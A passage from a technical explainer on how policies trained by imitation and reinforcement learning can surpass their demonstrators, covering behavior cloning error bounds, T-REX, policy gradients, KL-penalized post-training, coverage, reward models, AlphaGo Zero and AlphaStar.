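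That conclusion depends on how one measures the expert's work. Annotating an episode of 1,000 steps takes far more work than annotating ten steps. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual annotated situations and finds that an interactive method can need fewer of them than cloning does, provided that the expert can recover easily from mistakes.

The assumption that the learner can represent its expert is probably the hardest to satisfy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases without it in which the learner can represent a policy close to the expert's, but cloning selects one that is further away by a factor that grows with the length of the episode. Any objective that adds up errors step by step has this weakness. A different estimator avoids it in principle but is computationally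 impractical. AlphaGo's supervised network may also have been unable to represent its demonstrators, since it had to choose each move in one pass and they could read ahead.

Robots that learn by imitation have a further problem because their actions are continuous. A clone can choose exactly the same chess move as its expert, but it will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle, so it departs from the expert at the first step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert acts smoothly and predictably and disturbances to the system die out by themselves. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy that sent no control signal did worse than the clones at first but better in the end.

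The exponential result applies to clones that are themselves smooth and predictable, apart perhaps from some uniform noise. Simchowitz and colleagues find that it helps to commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or to use policies with more complex randomness. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can also limit the error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies action chunking and more varied data, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot solve the problem.

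### Why a copy can beat its models

All of these results measure how far a copy falls short of its expert. They don't show how a copy could do better, which depends on how it picks moves from its probabilities. The sampling temperature controls this choice. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it assigns to that move. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always picks the most probable move.

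Suppose that many players each find the right move 55% of the time and spread their errors evenly over nine wrong moves, at 5% each. A policy that copies them perfectly is also right 55% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. Near temperature zero, it picks their most common move, so it is right every time, as if the players had voted. The same is true with a single player, as long as the errors are random.

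Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The networks received each game as a string of text, without a board or the rules. To rate the networks, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

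| Highest player rating in the data | Result at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No improvement on the best players |

At temperature 1, none of the networks surpassed its players. For the network with the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where the gain was much larger. One would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

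Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect vanished at 1500 because those games were less varied. Random errors may account for the difference between a player rated 1000 and one rated 1500, but not between players rated 1500 and 2000. In common positions, the moves did become less varied as the rating cap rose, but that trend covers only three datasets. The effect might also have vanished because a small network that isn't given the board position can't play much better than 1500, whoever it learns from.

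An imitator can learn the right answer even when most of its demonstrators get it wrong. Abreu and colleagues invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, with independent errors. A language model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. This extends the chess result to a new setting but isn't an independent replication, because three of the paper's four authors also worked on the chess paper.

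### Errors that a vote cannot correct

A vote makes things worse when most demonstrators share an error. If 55% of players fall into a trap and 45% avoid it, a copy at temperature 1 avoids it 45% of the time, and a copy near temperature zero never does. A vote also cannot promote a good move that few people play, like move C in the three-move example. Zhang and colleagues caution that their effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

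An imitator can avoid some shared errors if people talk mostly about what they know. In another experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each simulated expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more often about those. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. An expert's choice to write about a fact was a sign that they knew it. Chess records lack this sign because players have to move in every position, including the ones they don't understand.

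Combining facts from different experts proved harder. When a question required two facts and no single expert knew both, the model scored 34%, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. It scored over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. Even these correct answers recombine what the experts supplied. Abreu and colleagues state that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

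Another approach, used in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), is to estimate each demonstrator's expertise. In a test with low-skilled demonstrators on a simulated walking robot, using fewer demonstrators made these estimates less accurate but did not substantially reduce the final reward. Without any labels, though, the method does something similar to clustering. Sorting behaviour into groups does not show which group is better, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

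### Learning the goal from ranked attempts

Rankings are one such source. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) starts with poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Most earlier methods looked for a reward that made the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, which ties the learner to the demonstrator's level. The paper's method, T-REX, looks for a reward that explains the ranking.

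A neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and T-REX adds these up over a demonstration. If two demonstrations i and j have totals S_i and S_j, the model's probability that j is the better one is

$$P(j \text{ better than } i)=\frac{e^{S_j}}{e^{S_i}+e^{S_j}}$$

If the network assigns two demonstrations total rewards of 2 and 3, for example, it gives a 73% probability that the second ranks higher. Training adjusts the network to make the known ranking more probable. In practice, it compares short extracts, so a few demonstrations yield thousands of training pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains a separate policy to maximise the learned reward.

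Even one comparison between attempts can provide information about the reward that demonstrations lack. Every behaviour is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so demonstrations alone can't rule that reward out. Knowing that one attempt is better than another does rule it out, because a zero reward scores all attempts equally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) generalises this by treating comparisons as extra constraints that narrow the set of possible rewards.

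Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. These are the scores in five of them, next to a form of cloning that learns without access to the recorded actions:

| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 586.8 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,345.8 |
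| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, though its scores are the best of three training runs. In Hero, the policy scored no points, which shows the risk of relying on a learned reward. When trained on demonstrations from human novices, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games. *SPLASH!* (2025), which extends this line of work to long tasks, notes that the reward is harder to learn in such tasks because their different sections are hard to compare.

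The rankings in the main experiments came from the games' true scores, so T-REX had some access to the reward, though only to its order. When Brown and colleagues used paid human raters instead, the raters ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. The group's later method needs no raters because it gets its rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy.

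Researchers disagree about how far such methods can go beyond their data. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes T-REX and similar methods as assuming that near-optimal behaviour is present in the demonstrations and only needs to be uncovered. It contrasts this with a robot whose human operator physically cannot demonstrate the best movement. But T-REX's Q*bert policy scored its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. The policy learned to do this during 50 million frames of its own play.

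## Why can training on outcomes carry a policy past its demonstrations?

The Q*bert policy found its trick because reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more probable, whether or not a demonstrator took them. A short derivation shows why this works even for a good action the policy seldom takes, but fails for one it never takes.

### The policy gradient

Take the position with moves A, B and C again, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If π(a) is the probability of move a and q(a) is its win rate, the expected reward is

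$$J=\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)$$

A learner can raise J by changing its weights in the direction of the gradient ∇J, the direction of steepest increase. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so

$$\nabla J=\sum_a q(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)$$

The learner cannot compute this sum because it does not know the win rates. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), so we can replace ∇π(a) with π(a)∇log π(a):

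$$\nabla J=\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\right]$$

The sum is now an average over moves that the policy itself plays. The learner can estimate it by playing many games, multiplying each move's ∇log π by the reward r, and averaging. This is REINFORCE, the rule behind AlphaGo's self-play stage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis of PPO and GRPO, two algorithms that developers use to fine-tune language models.

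The derivation also covers long episodes. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's weights. The learner therefore needs no formula for the opponent's replies or the reward.

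Suppose that the policy stores one adjustable number per move, called a logit, and turns the logits θ into probabilities with the softmax formula, π(a) = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b). The gradient for each logit is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_a}=\pi(a)\,\bigl(q(a)-J\bigr)$$

An update pushes a move up if it wins more often than the policy's average of 54.5%, and down if it wins less often:

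| Move | Probability | Win rate minus average | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.045 | −0.027 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.005 | +0.0015 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.255 | +0.0255 |

C is the rarest move, but it gets by far the largest upward push. One update with a step size of 1 changes the probabilities to 0.592, 0.304 and 0.104 and raises the win rate from 54.50% to 54.64%. Further updates keep favouring C, because its win rate stays above the policy's average until the policy plays nothing else.

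Cloning gives C no such push. The cloning gradient for each logit is the move's frequency in the records minus its current probability, so it is zero for a perfect copy, even though the reward gradient at that point is not.

AlphaGo's designers subtracted a baseline b from the reward, which reduces the noise from single games without changing the average update. The subtraction changes that update by b times the average of ∇log π(a) over the policy's own moves. This average is the gradient of the moves' total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

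If the learner subtracts the average win rate of 0.545 as a baseline, a win counts for 0.455 and a loss for −0.545. In the example, this cuts the variance of the push on C by a factor of about 3.5. The learner then needs around 120 games instead of around 420 before the average push on C is twice its standard error.

### When is a new policy better than the old one?

The gradient only describes very small changes. To compare two policies that differ a lot, we need the advantage A^π(s,a): the change in expected total reward if the policy takes action a in state s and then goes back to its usual behaviour. The third column of the table above lists the advantages of the three moves. The performance difference lemma relates them to the overall results of any two policies π and π′:

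$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) credits the lemma to Sham Kakade and John Langford's 2002 work, while *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces it to Howard in 1960.

For the proof, suppose the new policy plays a game, and before each of its moves we record the old policy's chance of winning from there. The first number is J(π), the old policy's overall win rate. After the last move we record the result, 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, which averages J(π′), the new policy's win rate. Each move changes the number, on average, by its advantage under the old policy, so the advantages add up, on average, to the difference between the two win rates. For a policy that always plays C, the sum is 0.255, the 25.5-point gap between the perfect copy and the best policy.

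Therefore, a policy that takes only actions with zero or positive advantage in every state it reaches cannot be worse than the old one. This argument does not depend on the demonstrator, so it does not limit the learner to the demonstrator's level.

The lemma averages advantages over the states that the new policy visits, but the learner has estimated them in states that the old policy visited. Suppose that the old policy always plays quietly, and that its network cannot distinguish positions X and Y. Every game passes through X. Attacking there has an advantage of +0.1, but it leads to Y in 90% of games, compared with 10% after a quiet move. Attacking in Y has an advantage of −0.4. On the old policy's games, always attacking seems to gain 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.06. But a policy that always attacks reaches Y in 90% of games, so the actual change is a loss, 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.26.

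Kakade and Langford's remedy was conservative policy iteration. It finds the policy that looks best according to the estimated advantages and mixes a small share α of it into the old one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{greedy}}$$

If the policy in the example attacks with probability α, its win rate changes by 0.06α − 0.32α². The first term is the gain predicted from the old data, and the second is the loss from reaching Y more often. The change is positive up to α ≈ 0.19 and largest near 0.09, so a small enough step raises the win rate even though the full step lowers it.

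*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) calls the lemma the backbone of this method and of PPO. The guarantee that every step improves the policy holds in tabular settings, where the policy has separate probabilities for each state, and in nearly tabular ones. Neural networks share weights between states, so algorithms such as PPO use the idea of small steps but lack the full guarantee.

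A policy can also stop improving while it is still far from the best, because it rarely visits the states where it could gain. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (2022) proves a bound on the remaining gap. The bound grows with the largest ratio, across states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the current policy does. Suppose the best player reaches a certain kind of endgame in 20% of games and the learner reaches it in 0.1%, a ratio of 200. Fixing the learner's play in that endgame might raise its win rate by only 0.1 percentage points as it plays now, but by 20 points if it played the rest of the game like the best player. Starting training episodes from many different positions helps, because the learner then practises in states it would rarely reach by itself.

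### Copying the result of a search

Search is a second way to improve the policy. A gradient step changes a move's probability slightly, but a search can find a much better move in a single position before any weights change, as AlphaGo's search did with move C. If the network then learns to copy the search, it keeps the improvement, and the next search starts from a stronger network. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call this expert iteration.

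In each round, the network, or apprentice, plays against itself to generate positions, and a tree search, the expert, chooses a move in each one. The apprentice trains on the expert's choices and then guides the next search. This is imitation learning with a demonstrator that improves from round to round. In the three-move example, a network that copied the visit shares of a 10,000-simulation search would raise its probability of playing C from 10% to over 90% in one round, whereas the gradient step above raised it to 10.4%.

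Anthony and colleagues tested the method on 9×9 Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their first apprentice copied a plain search that used no neural network. With additional training data, it matched that search, winning 87 of 162 games. A search guided by the apprentice beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations would have raised its win rate against the original to only 56%.

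They also compared training the apprentice to copy the move the search chose with training it to copy the share of visits the search gave each move. Both networks failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training penalises the network less for confusing those moves than for a serious blunder.

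Expert iteration learned stronger policies faster than REINFORCE when both started from the same imitation-trained network. Anthony and colleagues measured computation by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the random play-outs that only the search needs, so the true difference in computation is probably smaller. Their final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a leading Hex program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. They could not test the newer MoHex 2.0, which is about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board.

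Search can also recover moves to which the network assigns almost no probability. This version simulates every legal move in the current position at least once, however low its probability. Search requires the program to simulate the consequences of its moves accurately, which is easy in Hex and Go but often impossible elsewhere.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

In fine-tuning, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to stabilise training and preserve the base policy's existing behaviour. With π₀ as the base policy, the objective becomes

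$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where β sets the price of moving away from the base policy. The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

The objective equals β log Z − β D_KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is negative unless π equals π*, when it is zero, so π* maximizes the objective.

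Applied to the three moves, with each move's win rate as its reward, the formula gives:

| β | A | B | C | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 54.5% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 55.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 70.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 79.1% |

At β = 0.1, always playing C would win 80% of games, but a penalty of 0.23 would reduce its score to 0.57. The mixture wins only 70%, but its penalty is only 0.09, so it scores higher, at 0.61.

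The formula multiplies the base policy's probabilities, so an action with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes such an action as out of reach only for the current base model, budget and training process, since more data or a different model could make it reachable. A very rare action can become more likely and still be rare. If C had a base probability of one in a million and A stayed twice as common as B, the best policy at β = 0.1 would play C only about once in 60,000 visits.

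The formula also assumes that the learner already knows the reward of every action, although it may never try one this rare.

### How much the base policy has to contain

To make this dependence on the base policy precise, Huang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by the average number of attempts it needs to produce one best answer. For C in the example, that number is 1/0.10 = 10. The simplest way to exploit good coverage is Best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With 22 draws, the chance of missing C is 0.9²², or about 10%.

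Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why imitation should produce good coverage in the first place. They use a measure that depends on the number of attempts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, π is a policy that gives good answers, and π̂ is the trained model. The formula gives the share of π's answers that are at least N times less likely under π̂ than under π. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N succeeds if and only if this share is small.

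The usual score for imitation, the average log-probability, can be a bad guide to coverage. If a model gives probability zero to one answer in a thousand, its average log-probability is minus infinity, even though it misses only that small fraction. In an experiment with a graph-reasoning task, the model kept getting closer to its data by the standard measure while its coverage sometimes got worse. The main theorem, however, shows that training on log-probability can improve coverage faster than it improves the log-probability score, without the penalty for long answers that affects the score.

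Chen and colleagues assume that the training data already contain good answers to the task reasonably often. They prove that coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish the number of answers someone has to score from the number the computer has to generate. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best KL-penalised policy to its probability under the base policy. In the example with β = 0.1, it is 0.65/0.10, or about 6.5.

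According to these results, an algorithm without good coverage can still keep the number of scored answers low by deliberately seeking out informative ones, but it can't keep computation low. In the worst case, any algorithm that scores only a small part of all possible answers must generate a number of answers that grows with the coverage coefficient. The proof uses a case where a single good answer is hidden among a huge number of bad ones. The algorithm can either search an enormous space of policies or keep sampling from the base policy until the good answer turns up.

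Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It generates many answers from the base policy but obtains a score only when a pair of answers differs in a way that earlier pairs did not cover. The analysis assumes a simplified model in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features, so it does not show what training an actual language model would require.

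*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about policy gradients in another simplified model. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of scored attempts needed grows roughly as 1/α. When the base model does hardly better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

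Rewarding each correct step can remove this exponential growth. Random guessing needed about 10²⁰ attempts at the earlier task of twenty steps with ten options each. If a checker marks each step immediately, ten tries per step are enough, or 200 in total. But the checker has to judge whether an unfinished answer is on the right track, which is usually harder than judging whether a finished one is correct.

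Experiments support the basic point about coverage. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that never produced the target text earned no reward and learned nothing. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), outcome rewards improved only models that already succeeded occasionally.

Good coverage at the start can still disappear during training. Suppose the policy now plays A with probability 0.10, B with 0.899 and C with 0.001. The push is then 0.0043 on B's logit and 0.0003 on C's. Because B's logit rises much faster than C's, the next update lowers the probability of C, even though C is the best move and the win rate goes up.

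Huang and colleagues prove that this can become extreme by constructing a problem in which the base model gives a best answer at least one time in six, but REINFORCE first makes that answer exponentially rare and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. Expected reward rises during the first phase, so the problem is not visible in the training curve. The result holds even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. A fixed KL penalty does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to protect the best answer in time.

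Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong but measure it from a recent version of the policy, which is updated regularly. The formula for the best policy shows why this need not hold the learner back. Each round at β = 1 multiplies the probability of a move by exp(r), so ten rounds give exactly the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, a penalty one tenth as strong. Huang and colleagues prove that algorithms of this type find near-optimal policies with an efficiency that depends on the base model's coverage, again for models that train on top of fixed features.

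### Is it easier to judge an answer than to produce one?

The result of each game AlphaGo plays against itself is information that the human records did not contain. Developers of language models often have no such result to train on. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict the choices, and use its scores as the reward. They could instead train the policy directly on the choices, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the data it was trained on, yet using one usually works better than training the policy directly on the choices.

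In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) look for the reason. They first prove that both routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same set of functions as the policy.

They then compared the routes on a summarisation task, training both policies with DPO. The first policy trained on the original preferences. For the second, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, a reward model ranked them, and training used the best and the worst. The language model GPT-4o judged the results, and the second policy won by about 10 to 12 percentage points over a range of dataset sizes.

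One explanation is the generation-verification gap, which *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines as correct solutions being hard to generate but easy to verify. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing the route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If simple rules need less data to learn, a learner can first learn how to judge solutions and then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that meets that standard. This in effect limits its search to policies that are best by some simple standard.

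Several findings fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is the easier task. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would vanish if judging became as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways:

| Task | Gain from the reward-model route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | About 10 to 12 points |
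| Two-word summaries | About 1 point at best |
| Summaries scored by word overlap with a hidden reference text | None |

These tests are suggestive, but each changed more than the gap. Two-word summaries leave less room for one policy to beat another. In the word-overlap test, the reward model has to predict what the reference text contains, so its scores may have been poor. All the experiments used one family of language models and variations on a single task. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against this explanation, and they do not rule out that other explanations contribute.

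The main rival explanation is that a policy learns more from its own attempts than from a fixed set of attempts by others. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason more briefly and found that training on fresh samples from the current policy preserved accuracy, while training on a fixed dataset reduced it substantially. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a mechanism in which the policy generates good answers more often as it improves, so its own training data get better. The paper proves that a learner restricted to samples from the base policy can need far more data.

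Swamy and colleagues reply that the new samples get their scores from a reward model trained on the old preferences, so they contain no new judgements. That is true, but samples that add no information can still make a good policy easier to find, because Foster and colleagues' results show that the information needed to learn a policy is separate from the computation needed to find it. Swamy and colleagues looked for such a benefit by nearly tripling the number of prompts, and performance hardly improved. This result weakens the rival explanation but doesn't refute it, because adding prompts is different from improving coverage of the answers to each prompt.

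The size of the advantage is also in dispute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DPO and similar methods as only "a hair behind" and the choice of data as often far more important than the algorithm. The generation-verification gap on a task can also change with training. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), language models taught invented facts could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, but the gap usually closed with enough exposure.

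### What Go supplied

A judge that is easy to train may still be wrong, and a policy trained against it will learn its mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a dependable check must track the truth, take much less work than producing an answer, and stay accurate when a learner searches for ways to fool it. According to the paper, such checks exist only in formal domains such as game rules, mathematical proofs and running programs. In its simulation, selecting the highest-scored of 4,096 candidates achieved only half the gain of a perfect judge when the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. The simulation left out the way a policy adapts to the judge's errors during training.

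Go meets all three requirements. Its rules determine who has won, so on average REINFORCE shifts the policy's move probabilities in the right direction. They also determine what position follows from each move, so a program can search without playing on a real board. AlphaGo's designers could restart the game as often as they liked, from any position, and average out the noise over more than a million games. Under these conditions, a policy that tries a good move only once in 1,000 visits can still learn from it, because 1,000 visits take little computation.

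Self-play added an opponent about as strong as the learner. Against a fixed opponent that it beats 99% of the time, a learner loses only one game in a hundred and gets little evidence about which moves could be better. Against a recent copy of itself, it wins about half its games, which is the rate at which each result is most informative. But in the performance difference lemma, the opponent is part of the environment, so an improvement guaranteed against one opponent may not hold against another.

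## What do human demonstrations still contribute?

AlphaGo learned its first policy from human games, but a program can score a game of Go from the rules alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., October 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and trained without human games. It won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

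Leaving out human data worked less well in other games. Agents trained without it made almost no progress in StarCraft II and Minecraft, and those trained for Diplomacy learned a style of play that worked badly with people.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns without a human demonstrator

AlphaGo Zero uses one network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. The network takes as input the current board position, the seven positions before it, and whose turn it is. It outputs a probability p_a for each move a and an estimate v of the final result. Its weights start at random values.

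In each round, the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations, using p to decide where to look and v to judge the positions it reaches, without any rollouts. The share of visits that each move receives, π_a, is usually a much better guide to good play than p_a, so the program chooses its move from the visit shares. At the end of the game, the program stores each position with its visit shares and the result z. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

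$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains v to predict the result, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term is the behavioural cloning objective, with the search as the demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learns its moves by imitation, using the expert iteration method that Anthony and colleagues applied to Hex. At regular intervals, the newest network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

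The original AlphaGo also used human games to identify moves worth searching. AlphaGo Zero uses random noise for this. In the position where a search starts, a quarter of the prior probability comes from a random draw, so the search occasionally explores a move in depth even though the network gave it a very low probability. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program also samples its moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, that comes to more than a trillion simulations.

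### What the human games were worth in Go

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games from KGS. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a collection of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. Training on human games also gave it a head start in playing strength, but the self-play network overtook it within the first 24 hours of training.

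The human-trained network was not clearly better at predicting who would win the professional games. Silver and colleagues write that it was, but in their table its error is 0.207, higher than the self-play network's 0.177.

The 100–0 score is much better known than this comparison, but it is weaker evidence about human data. AlphaGo Zero beat the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo by that score after 72 hours of training, playing on one machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips against an opponent with 48. It had overtaken the older program after 36 hours, while that program had taken months to train. However, the two programs also had different networks. When the team trained several network designs on the same self-play games, the newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. A stronger AlphaGo Zero, with a deeper network and 40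 days of training, rated 1,446 points above the Lee Sedol version. Better network design could therefore account for much of the difference.

AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days then beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed inputs and rollouts, so this result doesn't show that starting from human games made it weaker.

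The rating of AlphaGo Zero's bare network is more relevant to whether a policy can surpass its demonstrators without search. The network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without looking ahead, while Fan Hui was rated 2,908 in the earlier tournament. If the ratings are comparable, as the team intended, the network would beat him in about 70% of games. The original AlphaGo's RL network was probably weaker than many of the amateurs in its training data. Copying a search over millions of games evidently put far more of the search's strength into the policy.

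AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard corner sequences, and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders late, though they are among the first things human beginners learn. The original AlphaGo's input had included the results of a ladder calculation.

The program still relied on some human knowledge. Its designers gave it the exact rules, a network suited to the grid of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected at the time that such programs may contain their programmers' implicit knowledge of how to build machines for problems like Go. His objection limits what we can conclude about learning from nothing, but it does not undermine the narrower finding that a Go program can become superhuman without demonstrations.

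DeepMind's AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, where it beat the leading programs Stockfish and Elmo. In both games, as in Go, a program can simulate every move exactly and the players' interests are completely opposed. Human data is harder to replace in problems that lack either property.

### StarCraft II: strategies that look bad at first

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's highest league in 2019.

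"Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning" gives an example of why exploration is so difficult. A policy that has learned to fight well with ground units will use air units badly when it first tries them, and will lose more often. Suppose, for illustration, that ground attacks win 50% of games, clumsy air attacks 20% and practised air attacks 70%. After the first few trials, the policy gradient makes air attacks rarer, so the policy never gets the practice it would need to reach 70%. A human who has mastered air attacks can show the policy how to use them well.

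AlphaStar used human data throughout its training. Its policy first learned to imitate players in the top 22% from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from the action probabilities it had learned by imitation. In some games, the policy also received a summary of what a human player had built, including the first 20 buildings and units, and earned extra reward for following it.

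The team tested these uses of human data in a smaller version of the experiment:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent is rated 418. Without human data, the learner remained well below this opponent, the weakest that comes with the game.

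Starting from a good policy was not enough either. Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning added only 84 Elo points to the imitation policy. The penalty added another 380, which by the usual Elo formula means it would win about 90% of games against the version without it. The human data seem to have helped most by keeping many ways of playing available during training. These runs used one map and one pairing of the game's three races. They were also much shorter than the full training, so a learner without human data might have improved with more time.

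In the full experiment, AlphaStar's imitation policies had an average rating of 3,699 on the public game server, above 84% of players but close to the bottom of the group they had copied. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, its three agents, one for each race, reached 5,835, 6,048 and 6,275, above 99.8% of ranked players. Whether they surpassed their demonstrators depends on which demonstrators are compared, because the last stage of imitation used winning games by players rated above 6,200, and only one agent finished above that rating.

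Vinyals and colleagues discuss a partial counterexample, OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 through self-play and beat a professional team. It didn't copy human games, but human knowledge of the game still guided it, because its designers wrote detailed rewards by hand, simplified some of the rules and programmed certain behaviours directly.

### Minecraft: a reward that random play never reaches

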